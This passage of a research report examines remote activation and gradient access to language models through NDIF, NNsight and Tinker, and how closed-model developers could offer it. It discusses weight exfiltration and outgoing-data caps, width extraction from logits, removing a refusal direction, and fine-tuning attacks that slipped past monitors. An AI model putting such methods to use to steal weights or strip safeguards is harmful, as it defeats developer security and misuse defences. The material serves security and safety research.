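A getter passes a value from the model to an operation in the experiment, and a setter passes a value from the experiment to an operation in the model. For example, to steer a model at layer 20, a getter takes the activation h from that layer, the experiment computes h + εv, and a setter passes the sum to layer 21. To remove a direction u, the experiment computes h − (h·u)u instead. In the "lie" example, a setter supplies the values of the three neurons and a getter reads the final output.

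The joined graph must not contain a cycle. Suppose a researcher wanted to read the output of layer 20 and use it to change the input of layer 10 in the same pass. Layer 20's output depends on layer 10, which would now depend on layer 20, so the server could compute neither. The researcher would have to run the model twice and use the value from the first pass in the second. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues state the rule as forbidding any path through the model from a setter, which writes a value, to a getter, which reads one. Taken literally, this would rule out their own example, which changes a middle layer and reads the final output. Presumably the rule applies only when the value being read helps determine the value being written.

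The server deletes each value as soon as no later step needs it, which keeps memory use low. The researcher marks the values they want with `.save()`, and the server returns only those. This is useful because activations are large. In Llama-3.1-70B, the residual stream has 8,192 entries per token at each of 80 layers, so at two bytes per entry, one token produces about 1.3 megabytes. A researcher who only needs a probe's score can compute it on the server and download a single number.

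The graph can also include the backward pass, so researchers can read the gradient of any value and replace it before it travels further back. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues show this on a toy two-layer network by setting one layer's gradient to zero and doubling the other's. Grant and colleagues needed the same kind of operation to force gradients towards or away from "evil". Testing activations and gradients separately in concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) also required it.

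In NNsight's 2024 design, the code in the block worked on placeholders, and NNsight recorded each operation on them. In June 2025, NDIF announced version 0.5, which dropped the placeholders and let researchers run any code in the block. PyPI's *nnsight*, the official description of version 0.8.4 from November 2026, explains that the code now receives the real value once the model has computed it. Researchers have to write their changes in the order in which the model runs, and this requirement alone probably rules out most cycles. The pattern of reading, computing, writing back and saving is the same. However, letting researchers run any code makes it harder for a host to check what they submit.

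### How many researchers share one model

On a conventional research cluster, each researcher reserves whole machines and loads their own copy of the model. NDIF instead loads one copy and runs everyone's experiments on it. Loading is slow and GPUs are expensive, so sharing a copy saves the most time and money when experiments are short. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, a job may last only a fraction of a second.

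Researchers can share a model only if one person's experiment can't affect another's. As Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described the service, NDIF prevents interference by accepting only operations on a permitted list and giving experiments no direct access to the weights. A researcher who wants to see what would happen if a weight were different can instead change the output of that part of the model during their own pass, which leaves the stored weights unchanged for the next person.

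NDIF put researchers' requests in a queue and ran them one at a time, each in its own pass, with plans to combine several people's requests in one pass later. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested the queue with 1 to 100 simulated users, who each asked for the output of one layer of Llama-3.1-8B on a prompt of up to 24 tokens. The median waiting time rose roughly in line with the number of users. The wait is tolerable when each request is tiny, but a training run would hold up the queue for much longer.

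### Speed compared with a cluster and with Petals

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with a conventional cluster on activation patching, using one batch of 32 short sentences. The table gives the times in seconds for Llama-3.1-70B and for three of the models they tested from OPT, an older open family.

| Model | Setup, cluster | Setup, NDIF | Patching, cluster | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
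| OPT-125M | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| OPT-13B | 5.97 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| OPT-66B | 23.70 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43.62 | 0.70 | 1.99 | 2.37 |

All of NDIF's speed advantage comes from setup, because the model is already loaded. The patching itself was slower on NDIF for every model, mostly because sending the request and the results takes time. For OPT-66B, NDIF saves about 23 seconds at the start and then loses 0.85 seconds on each batch, so a researcher with their own cluster would catch up after about 27 batches, far fewer than a training run has. To avoid the delay of a separate request for each pass, a researcher can use an NNsight session, which sends many passes to the server as a single request.

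Speed is also secondary for most researchers. The comparison is between NDIF and a cluster with enough GPUs, which many academics don't have.

Petals addresses the same problem by having volunteers each host a few layers of a model and pass the activations to one another over the network. To change an activation, the researcher receives it on their own computer, edits it and sends it back. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran private copies of Petals and NDIF on the same server, with one GPU and a connection of about 60 megabytes per second. The two were about equally fast when nobody changed any activations, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching because it edited the activations on the server that ran the model.

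The difference would matter even more in training. For a batch of 16 examples with 300 tokens each, in a model with 8,192 entries in its residual stream, the activations at a single layer come to about 79 megabytes. On that connection, they would take about 1.3 seconds to reach the researcher and as long again to return. The gradients would make the same round trip in the backward pass, so the transfers for one layer would add more than five seconds to each training step.

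### A European copy

NDIF's software is open, so other institutions can run their own version. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. The team followed NDIF's installation guide to set it up on a server with eight GPUs, then offered access to 16 researchers from seven European countries for about six weeks. The largest model, a 70-billion-weight version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, took up five of the GPUs.

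By the end of June 2025, the server had handled more than 700 requests on its busiest day and completed most of them. Participants mainly used activation patching and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into token scores. Some also trained probes. Participants rated the system 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use.

The problems matter for longer jobs. Models sometimes froze, and some models split across several GPUs crashed. Activation data took a long time to download. Each GPU could serve only one model, even if half its memory was empty. Heithoff and colleagues also tried the software on another university's supercomputer, where users get machines for fixed periods, and found that this arrangement poorly suited a service that must keep a model loaded. A short experiment can simply be restarted after a crash, but a training run loses everything since its last saved state.

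### What NDIF offers in late 2026

NDIF is now free for researchers and students who have a US affiliation or a collaborator with one. Others can use NNsight on their own hardware. NDIF runs on the Delta supercomputer at the University of Illinois and has a web application, Workbench, for running experiments without writing code.

NDIF offers only open models. NDIF's *Get Started* mentions several sizes of Llama 3.1 and the DeepSeek-R1 models. Its home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, also lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and an image generator. According to that page, researchers can have other open models, including checkpoints, loaded on demand. NDIF was recruiting testers for this feature in September 2025. If a developer has published checkpoints from a model's training, a researcher can use them to follow a probe's score across that training.

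The largest model on the home page, Llama-3.1-405B, is in the size range where Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on insecure code most reliably causes emergent misalignment. Few academic groups could run such a model themselves, so the question is whether NDIF would let them train it.

NDIF describes itself as an inference service, which means that it runs finished models. Reading and changing activations during a forward pass is its everyday business. The evidence on training is weaker and partly contradictory:

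- Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say NNsight can express weight updates and training loops, and their appendix has code for training a LoRA adapter on Llama-3.1-70B through NDIF. The code computes a loss and runs the backward pass on the server.
- The official description of version 0.8.4 says the same code runs locally or remotely. But its example with gradients runs locally, and its remote example only reads an activation.
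- Smithery's *nnsight remote interpretability*, an unofficial guide for AI coding agents, warns that gradients do not work in remote execution.

The unofficial guide may be wrong or describe a different version, but the 2024 code is only modest evidence. The LoRA example teaches the model to answer "Paris" to an almost blank prompt, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues report no results from it. It attaches the adapter only to the last layer, so the gradient passes through very little of the model. A second example trains a probe on Llama-3.1-405B but sets the activation width to 4,096, which is the width of the 8-billion-weight model. The 405B model has a width of 16,384, so the code would fail as printed. It seems to be an illustration of what a researcher might write rather than code that was run.

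Training a probe successfully does not show that methods such as preventative steering would work. A probe learns from activations the model has already computed, so the gradient only has to reach the probe's own weights. In preventative steering, the gradient has to pass back through most of the model's layers. Researchers planning a remote training run on NDIF can first check that a single backward pass works on their chosen model.

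### Preventative steering as a remote job

If remote gradients do work, NNsight's existing parts are enough to write preventative steering as a single session:

1. The researcher sends the training examples, the persona vector v, the layer and strength for steering, and the settings for the LoRA adapter.
2. The server creates the adapter's matrices, A and B, and an optimiser, the program that decides how far to move each weight.
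3. For each batch, the server runs the model with the adapter attached. At the chosen layer, a getter takes h and a setter puts back h + εv.
4. The experiment reads the model's token scores, computes the loss and runs the backward pass. The optimiser updates A and B, and nothing else changes.
5. After the last batch, the researcher saves A and B and drops v.
6. To test the result, the researcher runs the model with the adapter and without the vector.

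The adapter's weights, the optimiser's state and the vector all have to persist from one step to the next. Adam, a commonly used optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight it trains, and a run that lost them would behave differently afterwards. To resume after an interruption, the server would also need a record of which examples it had already used.

None of this takes up much space. Suppose the adapter has rank 16 and sits beside one 8,192 × 8,192 matrix in each of the 80 layers of Llama-3.1-70B. At four bytes per number, the sizes are roughly these:

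| What the server keeps | Numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter weights | 21 million | 84 MB |
| Adam's running averages | 42 million | 168 MB |
| Steering vector | 8,192 | 33 kB |

The model's weights take up about 141 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a server could store the training state of hundreds of researchers in less memory than a second copy of the model would need. LoRA also suits a shared service because the original weights never change, and in NNsight the adapter is an intervention that applies only to its owner's passes. If researchers trained all the weights, each would need a separate copy of the model and more than 500 gigabytes for Adam's averages.

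Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point to some precedent for this kind of sharing: S-LoRA and similar systems let many LoRA adapters use one base model at the same time. But those systems run already-trained adapters, and training also needs memory for the activations used in the backward pass.

The queue would be harder to deal with, because a long session would make everyone else wait. Grant and colleagues' training run took about 15 minutes on a 7-billion-weight model. A host could instead treat each batch as a separate job and run other people's requests in between. It would then have to store the state on the server, because a session returns only what the researcher saves. Sending the 252 megabytes of state would take about four seconds each way on the connection from the Petals test.

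The other methods would need small changes to the same job. For CAFT, the setter would replace h with a version that has the chosen directions removed. For BLOCK-EM, the host would add the autoencoder, and the reference pass with the adapter switched off can run in the same session. For reinforcement learning, the server would also have to generate and score answers before each update, which makes each step take much longer.

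### No closed model so far

NDIF has not shown that its approach works for outsiders on a closed model. Its website contrasts it with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which give users only black-box access. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the lack of access to such models a key limitation. They consider it technically feasible for companies to adopt the system while keeping their weights secret, and encourage companies to do so. In *NDIF resilient ecosystem*, NDIF's director, David Bau, has also outlined shared access to a model with a trillion weights.

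NNsight builds its skeleton of a model from a public configuration file, which gives the number of layers and the size of each part. Companies with closed models usually keep these details secret, so to use this design they would have to reveal them to researchers or hide them behind invented names and shapes.

The closest precedent is Garçon, a tool Anthropic had built by 2021 to let its own researchers inspect and modify large models on a remote cluster. Garçon ran whatever code they wrote, so sharing a model was unsafe. Each researcher needed a separate copy, which made Garçon expensive. It shows that a developer can give people remote access to the internals of a closed model, though in this case those people were the developer's own employees.

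## Could a developer offer this access on a closed model safely?

NDIF hosts only open models, but its director has proposed a version for closed ones in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024). Bau presents it as a middle way between keeping a model closed and releasing its weights, which a company can't take back if people misuse them. A host would keep the weights, and researchers would send it experiments written in NNsight. The same interface would cover activations, gradients and fine-tuning, so the proposal comes closer to training-time intervention than the other requests for access.

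Bau expects some hosts to be providers with technical safeguards against theft of the weights, and others to be neutral third parties with no competing products, because companies that adapt a model don't want to hand their training data to a developer who might become a rival. Safety researchers might also prefer a neutral host if they are checking a developer's claims and don't want it to watch. However, a neutral host needs its own copy of the weights, which gives thieves a second target. Most developers would probably rather run the service on their own machines.

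### A limit on outgoing data

Bau's main safeguard against theft is a limit on how much data can leave the host. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, however they broke in. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Anthropic already limits outgoing data for this reason.

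A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, is 2 terabytes. If the host limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, copying the whole model would take 200 days. The limit has to cover all users together, since a thief could otherwise open many accounts. A hundred researchers sharing it equally would each get 100 megabytes a day.

The theft would take 200 days if the thief copied the weights at full size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that compression could shrink them 16 to 100 times, which would cut the time to between 2 and 13 days. For the theft to still take 200 days at 100-fold compression, the host would have to lower the limit to 100 megabytes a day for everyone.

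Whether research fits within such a limit depends mostly on where the calculations run. The table assumes that each activation has 10,000 entries of two bytes each and that the limit is the original 10 gigabytes a day.

| Task | What leaves the host | Size | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a persona vector for one layer | One averaged vector | 20 kB | Under a second |
| Train a probe on the researcher's computer | 1 million activations | 20 GB | 2 days |
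| Train a probe on the host | The probe's weights | 20 kB | Under a second |
| Train a sparse autoencoder on the researcher's computer | 500 million activations | 10 TB | 1,000 days |
| Train a sparse autoencoder on the host | An autoencoder with 100,000 latents | 4 GB | 10 hours |

Training a sparse autoencoder often takes 500 million activations or more, which is five times as much data as the trillion-weight model itself. A download limit high enough to allow this would not protect the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for protecting models from the most capable state hackers, written with input from security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Thiergart and colleagues call for hardware that caps outgoing data, but warn that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need. To get around this, they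 propose doing the data-heavy work next to the weights and sending out only a summary.

A researcher who trains a closed model with preventative steering needs to get back only the test results. The LoRA adapter would be of no use elsewhere, because it works only with the original weights.

### Tinker's fixed operations

Tinker, the training service from Thinking Machines, takes a different approach to keeping users away from the weights. When it launched in 2025, it accepted a few fixed operations and ran no code from its users. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* lists them:

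- create a new LoRA adapter for a model;
- run a forward and backward pass on some examples, and store the gradients;
- update the adapter with the stored gradients;
- generate text with the adapted model;
- download the adapter.

The training program runs on the researcher's computer and calls these operations over the network. The operations are enough for most common kinds of fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning. The same design could protect the weights of a closed model, although the models on Tinker are open.

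Redwood Research recommends an interface like Tinker's for use inside AI companies. Its informed guess is that about 90% of the researchers there who fine-tune models do so with scripts on machines that can reach the weights. Such a researcher could copy the weights in pieces, or train and run a model without leaving a record. With an interface like Tinker's, they would have to break into the server first. Redwood names researchers who study model internals as the main group whose work doesn't fit this design.

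Tinker can also handle a loss function that the researcher writes, without receiving the function. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* describes how. The server runs a forward pass and returns log pₜ, the log-probability of each target token. The researcher's computer calculates the loss L and its gradient for each of these numbers, gₜ = ∂L/∂(log pₜ). The server then runs a second pass with a simpler loss,

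L′ = Σₜ gₜ · log pₜ

in which every gₜ is a constant. By the chain rule, L′ has the same gradient for the weights as L. The extra pass means 1.5 times as much computation, and a step can take up to three times as long. Fireworks AI offers the same arrangement.

A developer could extend this trick to BLOCK-EM's penalty. The server would send out the activations at one layer, and the researcher would send back the gradient of the penalty. But for 5,900 examples of 300 tokens each, the activations of the model in training and of the frozen original would total about 71 gigabytes. That is a week's allowance for the whole service, so the penalty would have to be computed on the server.

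By November 2026, Tinker had begun to allow something like this for ordinary losses. Thinking Machines' *ServiceClient* describes an early version of a feature that uploads a researcher's loss function and runs it on the server. The function may use only a standard mathematics library and PyTorch, and it can't choose between different steps depending on the data or bring in outside values. Tinker first converts the function into a list of operations and rejects it if it breaks these rules. Tinker therefore now runs a limited form of user code, and the feature resembles a small intervention graph. However, the function still receives log-probabilities rather than activations, and none of the operations in Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* returns or changes activations.

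### Could Tinker include activations?

Researchers debated this in 2025, soon after Tinker launched. The proposal was to add hooks, which are points in the forward pass where a user's operation can read or change the activations.

The first objection was that hooks would complicate the service and cover only some of the research. Each new operation might be safe alone, but users could find unsafe combinations. The second was that the service would be slow if a researcher's own computer had to calculate each change, because the server would stop in the middle of a pass and wait for the answer.

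The reply to the second objection was that the code that changes the activations can run alongside the model, as it does in NNsight. Most current interpretability work only reads or changes the residual stream, which takes very little computation. Removing four directions from a vector with 10,000 entries takes about 80,000 multiplications per token, while a large model performs billions. Some thought that being able to read and add to the residual stream, even at a single layer, would allow a large majority of the interpretability research people want to do on frontier models.

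Batching is a harder problem. A server runs many users' text through the model together, because this uses the hardware much more efficiently. LoRA makes it possible in training too, and Thinking Machines gives this as its reason for using LoRA: several training runs can share the same computers. Simple interventions need not spoil this. If job j steers with the vector vⱼ at strength εⱼ, the server can calculate

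h′ₜ = hₜ + εⱼvⱼ

for each token t that belongs to job j, and add nothing to the rest. All the jobs still go through the model in one pass. With arbitrary code, one slow or faulty experiment could delay everyone in the batch, and the server would have to make sure that each experiment touched only its owner's tokens.

The participants also disagreed about attack surface, the number of places where an attacker could try to break in. NNsight's engineers reportedly saw little risk of malicious code, because the system allowed only simple operations. The objection was that allowing even simple remote code gives an attacker far more to work with than allowing none. This seems right, and the engineers' reasoning doesn't apply to versions of NNsight that let researchers run any code. To benefit from checking, a developer would have to keep the stricter format, which allows only simple operations.

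### What activations reveal about a model

A cap on outgoing data does little to protect secrets that take up only a few bytes. One such secret is the width of the residual stream, which anyone who receives an activation can find by counting its entries.

Outsiders have found a model's width even without access to its activations. The last layer of a language model turns a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's width, into a much longer list of token scores, so the scores can vary in only d independent ways. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this fact to find the widths of two older OpenAI models, 1,024 and 2,048, and to recover their entire last layers for under $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make this harder.

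*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) uses the same fact to estimate GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096. It also shows that outsiders can use this fact to detect some kinds of unannounced changes to a model. Information that a developer considers a leak can therefore help outsiders hold the developer to account.

The last layer is a small part of a model. Carlini and colleagues judged that none of the methods for copying whole networks could handle a production language model. Such models are far larger than the networks those methods had copied, and they have parts, such as attention, that the methods couldn't deal with. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how someone could recover attention weights from a model's outputs, but only in a simplified setting.

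These results concern people who see only outputs. Activation access would presumably make the task easier, since a person who can read the stream before and after a layer sees exactly what that layer does. Gradients may be riskier still, since access to them was enough to copy a small two-layer network almost exactly in a 2019 study that Carlini and colleagues describe. Charnock and colleagues rate white-box access as the greatest security risk of their three levels, because it might let evaluators recover parts of the model or even its weights. Nobody seems to have measured how much activation access would help with a frontier model. Until someone does, a developer can reduce the risk by offering only a few layers and by returning scores and averages instead of whole vectors.

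Activations can also reveal training data. When a developer fine-tunes a model on a narrow subject, comparing the model's activations before and after can show what the subject was, even if the model is processing unrelated text. A developer that gave access to the activations of both the base model and the finished assistant might reveal something about its post-training, though post-training covers far more subjects and would be harder to infer.

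This access could also expose other customers' conversations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) describes how to reconstruct a prompt word for word from the activations at one layer. Researchers already know their own prompts, but if the server mixed up two users' tokens in a batch, one of them could read the other's conversation. Running a separate copy of the model for research would remove this risk but add the cost of its hardware.

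### Misuse of a model that stays on the server

Someone with this access can get harmful help from a model without stealing it, by removing its safeguards while it runs on the developer's servers and then asking their questions. A cap on how much data can leave the servers won't stop them, because the answers are far too short to reach it.

Removing a single direction from a chat model's activations can stop it from refusing requests, and fine-tuning can do the same. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues) examines defences that check training examples or answers one at a time, and shows that a data set can teach something dangerous even though every example in it looks harmless. The researchers' attacks worked on OpenAI's fine-tuning service and also got past a stronger monitor that they had designed. Activation access may therefore add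 only modestly to the risk of misuse for a developer who already offers flexible fine-tuning. It adds much more for a developer like Anthropic, whose recent models outsiders can't fine-tune.

A developer could instead judge the fine-tuning job as a whole. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) proposes an AI agent that does this before the customer can use the new model. The agent examines the data set, questions the model before and after training, and runs tests on both versions.

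Either kind of check would interfere with safety research. Experiments on emergent misalignment deliberately use harmful data, and their control runs are meant to produce a misaligned model. A filter that worked perfectly would block them, and OpenAI's checks have already hindered such work. Preventative steering also makes the training data a less reliable predictor of how the model will behave.

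So a developer would have to rely less on filters and more on knowing who the researchers are. It could also restrict what happens to a model after training, for example by allowing only an agreed set of test prompts, recording every answer and deleting the adapter at the end.

### Four designs

A developer could give researchers access in four main ways.

**A fixed menu of operations.** The researcher chooses from a list and supplies numbers, such as a layer, a vector and a strength. *vLLM-Lens* already works like this for open models that have finished training: a request can ask for the residual stream or supply a steering vector. For training, four additions to Tinker's list would cover the methods here:

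- return the projection of h onto a direction, or an average of h over many tokens;
- add a vector to h;
- remove a set of directions from h;
- penalise chosen latents for moving the wrong way from their values in the original model.

The last of these may not require uploading a whole autoencoder. In a standard autoencoder, each latent depends only on its own row of weights and its bias, zₖ = max(0, wₖ·h + bₖ). To penalise 20 latents in a model of width 10,000, the researcher would upload 20 such rows, or about 400 kilobytes. The researcher would need the full autoencoder only to find the right latents.

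A menu of operations is easy to secure and to batch, but it can't support a method that nobody has thought of yet. CAFT tested the effects of activations and gradients separately, and Grant and colleagues reversed part of the gradient, but a menu would have included neither experiment. Operations can also combine in unwanted ways. For example, a researcher who asks for 10,000 different projections of the same vector can rebuild the vector, even if the developer never meant to release it.

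With **checked intervention graphs**, the researcher writes an experiment and the server runs it only if every step is on a permitted list, as in NDIF's 2024 design. This leaves room for new methods, including the two gradient experiments. Checking is harder because the server has to assess the whole graph, not just its parts. Thiergart and colleagues point out that current AI chips have no mechanism to stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to smuggle out data. One solution they consider is to allow only operations that someone has verified to be safe both alone and together, which could be a lot of work.

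**The developer could run the researcher's code.** The researcher sends a program, the developer's staff read and test it, and the researcher gets back the results that the staff approve. Thiergart and colleagues' draft requires something close to this even for a company's own employees. Fine-tuning and interpretability work take place in sealed-off parts of the network, where only tested and signed code can run. Researchers could use almost any method this way, but the work would be slow, and they wouldn't get through many experiments if they had to wait days to fix a typo. Developing the program on an open model first would help, as would having the developer approve it once with some settings, such as the steering strength, that the researcher can change later.

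A vetted researcher could work at the developer's offices, much as an employee would. This option allows the most access, and it may become the only one for the best-protected models, because the draft standard forbids any connection between their network and the outside world. It also suits the fewest people. The same draft requires anyone entering the protected area without an escort to have the highest of five levels of clearance and to work in pairs.

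The table compares the designs. It is an analysis of what each method requires, not a report of anything a developer has tried.

| Design | Probes | Preventative steering | CAFT | BLOCK-EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu | Yes | Yes, if steering works during training | Yes, once the researcher has the directions | The penalty, if the developer builds it; the search only in part |
| Checked graphs | Yes | Yes, if gradients and the adapter persist between steps | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if the host also stores an autoencoder |
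| Developer runs the code | Yes | Yes | Yes, but people have to interpret the directions from approved results | Yes, but the search needs many rounds |
| On-site work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Preventative steering is the easiest of the three interventions to offer. The researcher can build the vector from averages and upload it once, without ever seeing an individual activation. CAFT needs somewhat more access, because people have to interpret its directions first.

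The choice also depends on what the developer wants from outsiders. A fixed menu would let them test whether preventative steering works on a frontier model. They couldn't use it to invent new methods on that model, though they could do that on open models.

### What it would cost the developer

Providing activation access takes a lot of engineering work, mainly because companies run their models on heavily optimised software. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes recording activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion weights. The server split the model across eight GPUs, cut long prompts into pieces and merged text from unrelated requests. Goodfire's engineers therefore had to modify the server, copy the activations out without slowing the model down, and work out afterwards which vector belonged to which token.

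The system processed 14,000 tokens a second on one machine with eight GPUs, so ten machines could record 3 billion activations in six hours. A simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken nearly a week. The data filled about 33 terabytes, 16 times the size of a trillion-weight model at two bytes per weight. Goodfire then built live steering on the same system.

This shows that reading and steering are practical at the scale of a frontier model, at least for a skilled team. It doesn't show that training is, because the server would also have to run a backward pass and keep each researcher's adapter. A developer may already have much of what it needs, though. Anthropic, for example, reads activations at that scale when it monitors post-training. The extra work would be making such tools safe to offer to people outside the company.

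Staff time could be the larger cost. Charnock and colleagues propose safeguards of three kinds, most of which need someone to set them up and watch over them:

| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| Technical | Access through an interface that never releases the weights; a log of who connected and what they did; encrypted file transfer |
| Legal | Confidentiality agreements; written rules on what the evaluator may do |
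| Physical | Background checks; escorts; rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them |

They also recommend giving each evaluator only the access the work requires and dividing sensitive duties between people. Shared evaluation standards would mean developers and evaluators don't have to negotiate every arrangement from scratch. More advanced tools, such as secure enclaves that let two parties compute together without revealing their secrets to each other, are not yet efficient enough for very large models. Some also require all parties to be online at the same time.

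Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer grey-box access now without much risk. They are more cautious about white-box access, which includes changing activations during training. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

A developer could start with a model it is about to retire. If open models are already better, neither a thief nor someone looking for dangerous help would gain much from its weights. Its architecture might still reveal secrets that also apply to newer models, so the developer would want to limit which layers researchers could access. GPT-4o, which OpenAI is about to shut down, would be a good candidate.
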